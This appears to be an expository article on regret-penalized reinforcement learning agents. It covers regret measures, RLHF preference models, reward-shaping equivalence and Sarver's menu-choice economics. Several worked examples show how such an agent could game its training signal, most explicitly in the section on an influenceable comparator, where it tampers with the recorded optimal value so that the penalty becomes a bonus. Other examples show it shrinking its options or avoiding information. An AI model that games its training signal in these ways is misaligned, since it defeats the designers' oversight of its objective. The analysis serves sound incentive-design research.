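# Incentive failures of regret-penalized agents: shrinking option sets and exploiting model uncertainty

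## What a regret penalty compares

Regret, in decision theory and machine learning, is the value of the best alternative in a stated set minus the value of what the agent chose. A driver who takes the motorway and arrives in forty minutes, when the back road would have taken thirty, has a regret of ten minutes. Researchers mostly use regret to evaluate learning algorithms, but a designer can also use it in training by subtracting a penalty proportional to regret from the agent's usual reward. Such a regret-penalized agent can raise its score by choosing better. It may also be able to do so by making the alternatives look worse or by moving to situations where there are none, neither of which helps anyone. Its room to do this depends on whether it can influence which alternatives are in the set or how they are valued.

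### Values and the objective

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. It takes an *action*, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. Its *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives every available action a probability in each state. The *discounted return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, each multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. The examples below set γ to 1, so delay does not reduce the value of a reward.

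Two further quantities carry most of the argument. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible from there on. The value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define the regret of a single step as the gap between them:

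$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

The gap is zero for the best action and positive for every worse one. A regret-penalized agent maximizes

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{measured regret}$$

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much a unit of regret costs. The word "measured" matters, because training can only charge for a number that some procedure produces. That procedure needs a comparator: the alternative, or its value, against which it measures the choice.

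In the usual theory, the comparator is fixed. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines regret as the shortfall in expected return relative to an optimal policy, and notes that minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing expected return. The equivalence holds because the task determines the optimal policy's return, and the agent can't change it. The equivalence is not guaranteed with an influenceable comparator, which is one whose measured value the agent can change through its actions.

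### Two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The narrow door leads to a guaranteed 5. The wide door leads to a room with two closed boxes, one holding 10 and the other 6. The agent does not know which is which and may open only one box.

Suppose that it takes the wide door and opens a box. Half the time it finds 10 and could not have done better. Half the time it finds 6, when the other box held 10, and falls short by 4. Hindsight regret, which judges the alternatives by how they would in fact have turned out, therefore averages 2 inside the room:

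$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10-6) = 2$$

Ex-ante regret is the expected value of the best available choice minus that of the choice the agent made, given what the agent knew when it acted. An agent that could not see inside the boxes expected 8 from each, so both values are 8 and the regret is 0, whatever the chosen box contains.

### Why a designer might want the signal

A low reward can mean that the agent chose badly or that the situation was hopeless from the start, and an agent learns slowly from a training signal that treats the two alike. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a planet whose three suns bring lethal heat at unpredictable times. A survivor who took shelter a day late would like to know whether going a day earlier would have helped, given how the suns actually moved. Imagining different sun movements would mix the effect of the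 decision with luck. The method therefore subtracts the returns that other actions would have earned under the same randomness. The subtracted number meets the standard condition that, given the state, it must not depend on the action being judged.

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, use regret the same way in robotics. Their proposed system infers the masses, friction and chance disturbances that were probably at work in a recorded attempt. It then tries other plans under those conditions and looks for the one with the highest expected return. The regret of the attempt is that plan's expected advantage over what the robot did. Positive regret means the failure came from the robot's choice of action, and zero regret means no action could have avoided it. The paper gives derivations and a plan for experiments but reports no results.

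As the designer hoped, hindsight regret doesn't penalize an agent for a storm that would have ruined every plan, but it still penalizes the agent for bad luck about which plan would have worked. In the two-box example, the agent that opened the wrong box receives a penalty of 4 even though its decision was sound. Ex-ante regret removes both kinds of luck, but whoever computes it has to know what the agent knew at the time.

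### Four choices that define the penalty

"Regret" is thus a family of measures, and a designer has to settle four things before the number means anything.

Regret penalties differ in which alternatives they compare with the agent's actual choices. The set may include every action available to the agent, or far fewer. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) searches in hindsight for better plans, but only among those that differ from the actual plan in at most *k* actions. For repeated decisions, *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) studies losses that train a model directly to minimize either external or swap regret. External regret compares the learner's whole record with the result of using the best single action throughout. Swap regret measures what the learner would have gained by replacing one action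 with another wherever it had played it. The two losses lead to robustness against different kinds of deviation, so the choice of alternatives affects the behaviour that training produces.

The designer must also decide whether to judge a decision ex ante, by its expected payoff, or in hindsight, by how it turned out. Knox and colleagues consider a safe action that pays 0 and a gamble that pays 11 or −10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the right choice. An agent that gambles and loses has an ex-ante regret of 0 and a hindsight regret of 10. An agent that plays safe has an ex-ante regret of 0.5, even when the gamble would have lost. Conversely, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a bad decision that looks excellent afterwards. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that instructions or the rating interface can influence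 which way they judge.

Regret penalties also differ in the point from which they make the comparison. The step-by-step formula restarts at each state, where $V^*(s)$ is the best the agent can still do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) instead compares an agent's action with the best other action using expectations taken from the start of the process. In a task without chance, the two measures differ if some steps are left out, but not if every step counts. The values of the intermediate states then cancel in the sum, leaving the optimal value at the start minus both the rewards collected and the optimal value at the end.

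In the door example, the best plan available at the start, judged in hindsight, was to take the wide door and open the box with 10. If regret is measured against that plan, the narrow door has a regret of 5 and the wide door an average regret of 2. If regret is measured only against the options in the room the agent reached, the narrow door has a regret of 0, because there was nothing else behind it, and the wide door still averages 2. The first measure therefore favors the wide door and the second favors the narrow one, although the doors, boxes and rewards are the same.

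Finally, a regret penalty depends on whose model computes the comparison. An action the agent did not take has no recorded outcome, so its value has to come from a causal model, which predicts what would happen, or would have happened, under actions not taken. This model may be a simulator the designer controls, a separate learned system, or the agent's own model of the world, which changes with its experience.

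Data alone will not settle the matter. Suppose that long records show 10 in half of all openings of the left box and 6 in the other half, and the same for the right. Since the agent opens one box per visit, three accounts fit equally well:

| Account of the boxes | Expected value of either box | Average hindsight regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always one 10 and one 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Always two alike | 8 | 0 |
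| Contents independent | 8 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues prove the general point that two models can agree on everything observable about each action taken singly and still disagree about what switching actions would have done in a particular case. The regret of an executed action therefore depends on the model's assumption about how the possible outcomes are related. The same unseen comparison underlies counterfactual harm, which *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as an individual's loss when the action that is better on average is worse for them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists regret analysis among the uses of such comparisons and requires a calibrated estimate of the hidden circumstances behind them. It describes the result without such an estimate as merely "conditional generation with causal language attached".

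### Regret in current training

Regret already has a place in the training of language models, though mostly as part of a theory about the people who rate their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two pieces of behaviour and a model of their preferences turns the verdicts into a training signal. The common model assumes that people prefer the piece with the larger sum of rewards, its partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people prefer the piece with less regret:

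$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \text{logistic}(\text{regret of second} - \text{regret of first})$$

The logistic function turns a difference into a probability, and a difference of zero gives one half. The simplest illustration is a grid where each step has a reward of −1 and the aim is to reach a goal. Two clips that are each two steps long have the same partial return, −2, even if one moves toward the goal and the other moves away from it. The regret model predicts a preference for the first, which most people would also prefer.

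To test this on people, the researchers taught subjects a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from the 50 who understood it. The regret model predicted held-out preferences moderately better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and random guessing scores 0.69). However, the game involved no chance, so the data cannot show whether people judge by ex-ante regret or by how things turned out.

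Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, extended the idea to chatbot fine-tuning. If raters judge by regret, the function learned as a reward is actually an estimate of $Q^* - V^*$, the negative of regret. Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, hypothesized that annotators do judge this way, which would help explain why the method works. But the predominant fine-tuning method follows from either preference model, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes, so its success isn't evidence for one model over the other.

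The most developed version for language models is Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), from *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026). In RePO, regret is the optimal policy's value minus the value of the output under the policy that generated it. Each step is evaluated as if that same policy continues, rather than as if the agent acts perfectly afterward, as in Knox's formula, so later mistakes also count against earlier steps. RePO's score has one part that matches Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and another that measures how far the generating policy later departs from the optimal one.

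On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, RePO raised the length-controlled win rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 55.1%, compared with 32.9% for DPO. It also beat DPO on eight of ten mathematics scores across two model sizes. But Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from simple good-or-bad labels, scored above RePO on all five mathematics benchmarks with the larger model. RePO is a competitive way to interpret preferences, but these results do not show that regret is the only correct interpretation.

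They also do not show what happens to an agent that is penalized for its own regret. In preference learning, regret describes how a rater reached a judgment. In RePO's experiments, the pairs of answers existed before training, and the model could not remove an option from them. A regret-penalized agent faces situations that its own earlier actions produced, and it is penalized for the regret measured in those situations.

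A closer precedent is *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which trains two agents in the same environments and rewards each with its own return minus the other's best return over several attempts. This training signal is based on regret, but the comparator is another agent's performance, which, according to the paper, the first agent can't control. Counterfactual regret minimization is different, despite its name. It is a method for solving games that totals the regret for each action at each decision point and derives the next strategy from the totals, as *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) explains.

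### The suspected failures

If the agent can influence the comparator, four failures seem possible. It may shrink its own option set, since it cannot fall short of an alternative that no longer exists. It may avoid information, if a better option adds to its measured regret only once somebody has discovered it. It may keep the causal model vague, so that the model never assigns a high value to any action the agent did not take. It may also offset, which means taking a later action only to reduce a penalty it has already incurred. Offsetting is a known problem with impact penalties, which penalize an agent for changing the world relative to some baseline.

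## When a regret penalty leaves behaviour unchanged

One version of the regret penalty creates none of these incentives. If the agent is penalized at every step for its correctly computed ex-ante regret, the same policy is best for every value of λ. The proof is short, and each failure comes from violating one of its assumptions.

### The intermediate values cancel

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy π, which may be a poor one. By definition, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected reward $r_t$ of the step plus the discounted optimal value of the state that follows. The regret of step $t$ is therefore, on average,

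$$V^*(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Discounting these terms and adding them up gives

$$\big[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - \gamma V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma V^*(s_1) - \gamma r_1 - \gamma^2 V^*(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

Every optimal value after the first appears twice, with a minus sign when the agent is about to enter the state and with a plus sign once it is there. The pairs cancel, and only the optimal value of the starting state and the discounted rewards remain:

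$$\text{expected total regret} = V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0)$$

This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved by the same cancellation in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Their lemma compares any two policies, and here one of them is optimal. Their version assumes γ below 1, so that terms far in the future shrink toward zero. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) proves the version for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, which applies to the two-door example.

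Subtracting λ times the total regret from the agent's expected return gives

$$V^\pi(s_0) - \lambda\big[V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0)\big] = (1+\lambda)\,V^\pi(s_0) - \lambda V^*(s_0)$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so a policy that was better than another without the penalty is still better with it, by a margin 1+λ times as large.

In the two-door example, the optimal value at the start is 8, the expected value of a box. An agent that takes the wide door has no ex-ante regret at either step, so its score is 8. An agent that takes the narrow door faces no further comparisons, but it incurs a regret of 3 on entering because the better door was still open when it chose. Its score is 5 − 3λ, so it gains nothing by shrinking its option set.

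### Breaking the assumptions

The proof assumes that the values are correct and that the penalty applies at every step, including steps that remove options. It also assumes that the penalty has the same discount factor and time horizon as the reward, and that the agent can't change the comparator.

How much damage a broken assumption does depends on the agent. A perfect planner always finds and carries out the policy with the highest score. An optimal policy has no ex-ante regret, so it receives the full $V^*(s_0)$ without penalty, even if the designer penalizes only some steps or weights them unevenly. No other policy can score higher, because correctly computed regret is never negative. (Hindsight regret is different, since even the best policy incurs some.) An agent that expects to make mistakes can still have an incentive to exploit gaps in the penalty. Learning agents make many mistakes,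 partly on purpose, because they have to try actions to learn what those actions achieve.

**Wrong values** can lead even a perfect planner to choose badly. Suppose the evaluator believes that the boxes hold 4 on average, when they actually hold 8. The evaluator then rates the narrow door best and gives the wide door a regret of 1. The agent scores 5 for the narrow door and 8 − λ for the wide one, so a perfect planner takes the narrow door when λ is above 3. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) has a similar case in a row of cells. The comparison there uses a person's mistaken beliefs about where moves lead, and a reward built from it is high for moving left from the leftmost cell, even though that move leaves the agent in place and reduces its actual reward.

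Leaving a step unpenalized is harmless if the agent plans perfectly, but it can lead a fallible agent to choose the worse door. Suppose the boxes are labelled, and the agent gets 10 if it reads the labels correctly but misreads them a quarter of the time. It can expect 9 from the room behind the wide door, with an average regret of 1. If regret is penalized at every step, the wide door scores 9 − λ and the narrow door 5 − 5λ, so the wide door is always better. If the designer penalizes only the choice between boxes, the narrow door scores 5. When λ is above 4, the agent then does better by avoiding the room, which gives up 4 units of expected reward to avoid a penalty on an average loss of 1.

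**A different horizon** for the penalty than for the reward lets an agent gain by putting off its mistakes. Suppose a delicate repair is worth 10 if done flawlessly, and the agent expects its mistakes to lower the value by 1 if it works today and by 2 if it works tomorrow, when the light is worse. A flawless agent would earn 10 on either day, so postponing adds no regret in itself. If the reward counts both days but the penalty counts only today, working today scores 9 − λ and working tomorrow scores 8. When λ is above 1, the agent waits and does the job worse. A penalty that discounts tomorrow's regret by more than half has the same effect once λ is large enough.

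A perfect planner would be indifferent between the two days, but it goes wrong if the mismatch is in the values themselves. Suppose the narrow door gives its reward on entry and a box gives its reward one step later. Also suppose the evaluator uses a discount factor of 0.5 to compute values, while the reward is undiscounted. At the start, the evaluator values the room at 4, and the result is the same as with the evaluator that misjudged the boxes.

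**An influenceable comparator** is the most serious case, because a perfect planner may sacrifice return to exploit it. The regrets at each step add up to the optimal value at the start minus the agent's expected return, so a designer might penalize that total directly, using a record of the optimal value made at the start. In the doors example, the recorded value is 8. Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of return to change the record to 3. If it then takes the wide door, its return is 7 and its measured regret is 3 − 7 = −4, so the penalty becomes a bonus of 4λ. Its score is 7 + 4λ, compared with 8 if it leaves the record alone, so tampering gives a higher score when λ exceeds ¼.

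The obvious repair is to count negative regret as zero. This stops the perfect planner, which would now get 7 instead of 8, but not the agent that misreads labels. With labelled boxes, the record is 10, and the agent scores 9 − λ if it leaves the record alone. If it gives up 1 to lower the record, it scores 8 with no penalty, which is better whenever λ is above 1.

An agent can also influence the comparator without altering any record if the evaluator values alternatives by what the agent itself would do after choosing them. In the labelled boxes example, an agent might go through the narrow door but would have picked the 6 if it had taken the wide one. The evaluator values the wide door at 6 and finds a regret of 1, although a competent agent would have earned 5 more. Kakade and Langford describe the general problem: a policy can look nearly unimprovable in the states it visits and still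 be far from optimal, because the optimal policy spends its time in other states. A perfect planner would still find the optimal policy, but an agent that learns by small improvements may be slow to do so.

### A regret penalty is a form of reward shaping

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to guide a learner, a practice known as reward shaping. It can go badly wrong. In a well-known case, an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead, collecting the bonus each time round. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds to each step

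$$\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potentials cancel just as the optimal values did, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can add such a term and multiply the reward by a positive number without changing which policy is best.

A regret penalty does both. Written with the reward and next state that actually occurred, the penalized reward of one step is

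$$r_t - \lambda\big[V^*(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})\big] = (1+\lambda)\,r_t + \lambda\big[\gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\big]$$

This is the original reward multiplied by 1+λ, plus a shaping term whose potential is λ times the optimal value.

The shaping result requires less than the proof about regret, because the potential does not have to be correct. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to use rough potentials and revise them during training. A regret penalty can have the same tolerance if the evaluator computes it from actual outcomes instead of looking up a value for the action. For the evaluator who values the room at 4 and the start at 5, an agent that goes through the wide door has a regret of 1. In the room it earns 8 on average where the evaluator expected 4, so its measured regret there is −4. Its total regret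 is −3, which gives it a score of 8 + 3λ, against 5 for the narrow door. The evaluator's error cancels out, and the wide door leads by 3(1+λ), as it does with correct values.

This works only if the evaluator keeps the negative regret of −4. If a designer assumes regret can't be negative and replaces the −4 with zero, the score returns to 8 − λ and the agent chooses the wrong door again. The same repair stopped the perfect planner from tampering with the record, but it does harm here.

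Because of this cancellation, an agent that can change the value the evaluator gives to a later state gains nothing, provided the evaluator uses the changed value both times that state appears in the sum. The agent does gain if it can change the value between the two appearances, or change the starting value, which appears only once. Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that researchers proposed a method for turning any reward into such a potential, and others later showed that it could change the optimal policy.

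*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must also be zero in every state where the task ends. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every other state has a potential of −10. Each ordinary step then gives a bonus of 1, and the last step gives 10. An agent that finishes at once earns 10, and so does one that wanders forever, because its discounted bonuses add up to 10. If the final state also had a potential of −10, the last step would give only 1, and the agent would gain by never finishing. The guarantee is that the discounted total is the same for every policy. The steps around a loop may still all carry positive bonuses, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. This qualifies the common claim, made by Wiewiora (2003) in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization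 are Equivalent*, that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from shaping.

### Impact penalties that cancel down to the final state

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, use the same cancellation for a different purpose. Their penalty is meant to discourage side effects, and it starts from a distance $d$ between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. As Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, present it, the agent pays at each step for the change in that distance:

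$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - d(s_t, b_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the baseline state at time $t$. The distance is zero at the start, before the agent has done anything. Everything in between cancels, and the total over $T$ steps is $\gamma^T d(s_T, b_T)$, the discounted distance at the end. A robot that moves a vase out of its way and later puts it back pays for the first act and gets the same amount back for the second.

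The two penalties have opposite effects because a different end of the sum remains in each. The regret penalty leaves a term for the starting state, which no policy can change. The impact penalty leaves a term for the final state, which depends on what the agent did, so this penalty can change which policy is best. Griffin and colleagues intend this effect because it gives the agent an incentive to take into account the state in which it leaves the world.

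A regret penalty gains an extra final term if training stops an episode early while the evaluator still counts the rewards that could have followed. This term can change behaviour. If the door task stops after one step, the narrow door has paid 5 and the wide door nothing, so an agent without the penalty prefers the narrow door. With the penalty, the narrow door scores 5 − 3λ and the wide door scores 0. When λ is above 5/3, even a perfect planner switches to the wide door, which leads to the state with better prospects.

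### What a neutral penalty is good for

A penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged can still help an agent find that policy sooner. Ng and colleagues report that suitable potentials can substantially reduce learning time, and the door task cut short after one step suggests why. An agent early in training that learns mainly from immediate rewards gets 5 behind one door and 0 behind the other. With λ at 2 it gets −1 and 0, so the immediate reward is already higher behind the better door.

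Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping bonuses with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its initial Q estimates. Given the same experience, both make the same updates, and they also choose actions alike if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates. A regret penalty therefore gives the learner a head start. If its rewards are multiplied by 1+λ and its estimates start at zero, its estimate for the best action in each state has to reach (1+λ)V*. Adding the penalty is equivalent to starting its estimates at λV*, which is 90% of the way there when λ is 9.

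In the extreme case, the agent trains on negative regret alone, without the ordinary reward. Knox and colleagues analysed this case in their work on preferences. The potential is then V*, which, as *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) explains, makes the optimal value zero in every state. The best action always scores 0 and any worse action immediately scores below 0, so the agent no longer has to look ahead.

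However, someone has to know V* already, and knowing it exactly amounts to having solved the task. In practice the designer would have an estimate, perhaps from a simulator, and a bad estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that in goal-reaching tasks, initial estimates that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

The factor 1+λ can also affect the behaviour of an agent that does not always take the best action. Many learners choose at random, with probabilities that favour higher-valued actions. Under one common rule, the odds of choosing the better of two actions over the worse are $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where Δ is the difference in value and τ is a fixed temperature. With τ = 3 and the doors worth 8 and 5, the agent chooses the wide door with odds of about 2.7 to 1. A penalty with λ = 1 doubles the difference in value, which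 raises the odds to about 7.4 to 1. The ranking of the doors is the same, but the agent takes the worse one less often.

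## Why fewer options can mean less regret

A perfect planner has no ex-ante regret, but it can still have hindsight regret, and the amount depends on which other options were available. An agent that expects to be penalized for hindsight regret may therefore gain by giving up options before it chooses. Economists worked out this incentive for people who anticipate regret, and their model has the same form as a regret-penalized agent's objective.

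### The value of a menu

Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, studies a person who first picks a menu, the economists' word for an option set, and later picks one item from it. She makes both choices before she knows what she will turn out to like. Her value for a menu $A$ is

$$V(A) = \max_{p \in A}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[u(p) - K\big(\max_{q \in A} u(q) - u(p)\big)\Big]$$

Here $u(p)$ is how much she ends up liking item $p$, and the expectation averages over the ways her tastes may turn out. The inner bracket is her hindsight regret. The number $K$, which is zero or more, is the strength of her regret and does the same job as λ. Collecting the terms in $u(p)$ gives

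$$V(A) = (1+K)\,\max_{p \in A} \mathbb{E}[u(p)] \;-\; K\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{q \in A} u(q)\big]$$

The first term depends only on the item with the highest expected value, which is the one she picks. The second contains the expected hindsight maximum, which is what she would get on average if she knew in advance which item would turn out best. A new item raises the first term only if it is better on average than everything already on the menu, but it raises the expected hindsight maximum if it has any chance of turning out best. Adding an item she will not pick therefore does not change the first term, and it can lower the value of the menu but not raise it.

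Sarver's example is a choice of restaurant by someone who is equally likely to turn out to prefer beef or chicken:

| Dish | Value if she prefers beef | Value if she prefers chicken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3 to her, and one that serves only chicken is worth 2.5. At a restaurant that serves both, she orders beef, and half the time she wishes she had ordered chicken, which would have been better by 2. That restaurant is worth 3 − K. For any K above zero, she prefers the beef-only restaurant, although she would eat beef at either. When K is above 0.5, she even prefers the chicken-only restaurant to the one with both dishes, accepting a meal that is worse on average so that she has no other dish to compare it with.

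The two doors work the same way. Behind the wide door the agent expects 8 from a box, and the hindsight maximum is 10, so the room is worth

$$(1+\lambda)\times 8 - \lambda \times 10 = 8 - 2\lambda$$

The agent prefers the sure 5 behind the narrow door once λ exceeds 1.5. Even with a smaller penalty, it would give up as much as 2λ of reward to have one of the two boxes locked at random before it chose. It would still expect 8 from the other box, so locking one would do nothing except remove its regret.

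### How much regret an option adds

Suppose the room holds any number of boxes, each of which independently contains 10 or 6 with equal chances. More boxes do not help an agent that can't see inside them, but they make it more likely that one of the others held 10:

| Boxes | Expected reward | Expected hindsight maximum | Average regret | Narrow door wins when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | never |
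| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.75 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 8 | 9.996 | 1.996 | 1.50 |

The second box does most of the damage, and after the fourth there is little left to add.

An extra option is worth having if it raises the best expected value by enough, relative to what it adds to the hindsight maximum. From the rearranged formula, the condition is

$$\frac{\text{rise in best expected value}}{\text{rise in expected hindsight maximum}} > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

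When λ is 1, adding an option helps only if it raises the expected value by more than half as much as it raises the hindsight maximum. Adding beef to a chicken-only menu raises the expected value by 0.5 and the hindsight maximum by 1.5, a ratio of one third, so it helps only if λ is below 0.5.

Adding an option creates no regret if that option can't turn out best, and it removes all regret if the option is certain to turn out best. If the original room gained a third box that visibly held 11, the agent would take it and have no regret at any λ. The incentive to shrink the menu disappears if the agent always knows which option will turn out best, and partial knowledge weakens it. In the example with labelled boxes, where the agent reads the labels correctly three times in four, the two-box room is worth 9 − λ. A single box with unknown contents is worth 8, so the second box is worth having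 as long as λ is below 1.

Sarver's model leaves out this kind of knowledge, because the person learns nothing useful before she picks. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) presents a more recent model of menu choice that includes it. That model compares an informed choice with the value attainable under perfect hindsight, and its main axiom identifies the kind of flexibility that always helps. People in the model may still prefer to commit in advance, because they expect others, or their later selves, to judge the decision in hindsight.

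### What menu choices reveal

The claim that an unchosen option can't help is also the main axiom of Sarver's theory, which he calls dominance. In symbols, where $\{p\}$ is a menu containing only $p$ and $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as":

$$\text{if } \{p\} \succeq \{q\} \text{ and } p \in A, \text{ then } A \succeq A \cup \{q\}$$

In standard theory, a menu is worth as much as its best item, so the two menus at the end would be equally good. Dominance also allows the larger menu to be worse. Sarver's representation theorem shows that a person's ranking of menus fits his formula, for some K and some probabilities, if and only if it satisfies dominance and three standard axioms. The three axioms require that the person can rank all menus consistently, that the ranking doesn't jump when a menu changes slightly, and that mixing two menus with a third in the same proportions doesn't reverse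 their order.

The theorem gives economists an observable pattern to look for in people, whose regret they can't see directly. The designer of a regret-penalized agent already knows the formula, so the other direction of the theorem is more useful here. Any agent that maximizes this objective obeys dominance, which means it never gains from an added option that is no better on average than one it already has, and it may give something up to remove that option.

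However, Sarver shows that an agent's menu choices can't distinguish strong regret from great uncertainty. An agent with λ at 1 that expects an average regret of 2 values the two-box room at 6, and so does an agent with λ at 2 that expects an average regret of 1. The second agent might believe that the contents of the boxes are independent.

### Regret and the choice within a menu

The agent can change the hindsight maximum by choosing a different menu, but once the menu is fixed, the maximum is the same whichever item it picks. The item with the highest expected value therefore also has the lowest expected regret, so the penalty doesn't change the agent's choice. At the restaurant with both dishes, beef scores 3 − K and chicken scores 2.5 − 1.5K, so beef scores higher at every K.

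A designer who tests such an agent only on fixed sets of options would therefore see it behave like an ordinary reward maximizer, no matter how large λ is. The distortion appears only when the agent has some control over which options it faces.

This depends on the penalty being proportional to regret, with the same weight in every case. Sarver also considers a version in which the strength of regret varies with the outcome. Suppose the person feels regret only when chicken would have been better, with a weight of 1. Beef then scores 2 and chicken 2.5, so she orders chicken although she expects to like beef more. A designer could produce the same distortion by penalizing one kind of mistake more heavily than another. Sarver proves that the version with varying regret allows exactly the same menu rankings as a certain model of temptation, in which people limit their options to avoid the effort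 of resisting some of them. An observer could not tell from the choices alone which explanation was right.

In regret theory, regret also affects the choice within a menu. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) describes a decision maker who will accept a lower financial return to avoid regret, and argues that this would explain some of the ways people depart from expected utility. Loomes and Sugden developed a similar theory the same year. In these theories regret is nonlinear, so a shortfall of 8 can cause more than four times as much regret as a shortfall of 2.

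Squaring the regret can make an agent choose a safe option over one with a higher average payoff. Suppose a risky option pays 10 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise nothing, while a safe option always pays 8. The risky option pays 9 on average. It falls short by 8 a tenth of the time, and the safe option falls short by 2 the rest of the time. Average regret is 0.8 for the risky option and 1.8 for the safe one, so a penalty proportional to regret widens the risky option's lead. But the average squared regrets are 6.4 and 3.6, so with a squared penalty the agent switches to the safe option once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 0.36.

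Nonlinear regret can also make preferences run in a circle. Take three options and three equally likely cases:

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Every option is worth 2 on average. When only A and B are available, A falls short by 1 in two cases and B falls short by 2 in one, so A has the lower squared regret. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A. All three tie when all are available, and removing any one decides which of the other two wins. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden accept that regret theory allows such cycles. They show that, under a generalized version of the theory, a person with cyclic preferences would not keep switching forever, and nobody could bankrupt them through a series of trades.

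A designer might want to square regret to discourage large mistakes. This would remove the one protection that Sarver's linear form provides, and the agent would still have a reason to shrink its menu.

### Is narrowing the menu itself regrettable?

An obvious objection is that someone who picks the beef-only restaurant and then finds she would have preferred chicken can still regret her choice of restaurant. If so, avoiding the longer menu has not spared her regret.

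Sarver takes up the objection by adding a second kind of regret. The person compares her meal with the best dish on the menu she chose, with weight $K_1$, and also with the best dish on any menu she could have chosen, with weight $K_0$. If she picks item $p$ from menu $A$, her score is the average of

$$u(p) - K_0\big[\max_{\text{all menus}} u - u(p)\big] - K_1\big[\max_{A} u - u(p)\big]$$

Collecting terms gives

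$$(1+K_0+K_1)\,\mathbb{E}[u(p)] - K_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{A} u\big] - K_0\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\text{all menus}} u\big]$$

The last term is the same whatever she does, so it can't affect her choice. Dividing the rest by $1+K_0$ gives the original formula again, with an effective weight of

$$K = \frac{K_1}{1+K_0}$$

Regret about the menu therefore weakens her incentive to narrow the menu but does not remove it. A larger $K_0$ makes her care more about having a good item and relatively less about having few alternatives.

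The two-door example confirms this. With $K_1$ at 2 and no regret about the door, the narrow door scores 5 and the wide door scores 4. Setting $K_0$ to 1 lowers the effective weight from 2 to 1, below the threshold of 1.5, and the agent takes the wide door. The narrow door now scores 0 because it falls short of the best box by 5. The wide door has an average regret of 2, counted once with weight 1 and once with weight 2, so it scores 8 − 2 − 4 = 2. Raising $K_1$ to 4 brings the effective weight back to 2. The wide door then scores −2, and the agent returns to the narrow door, which still scores 0.

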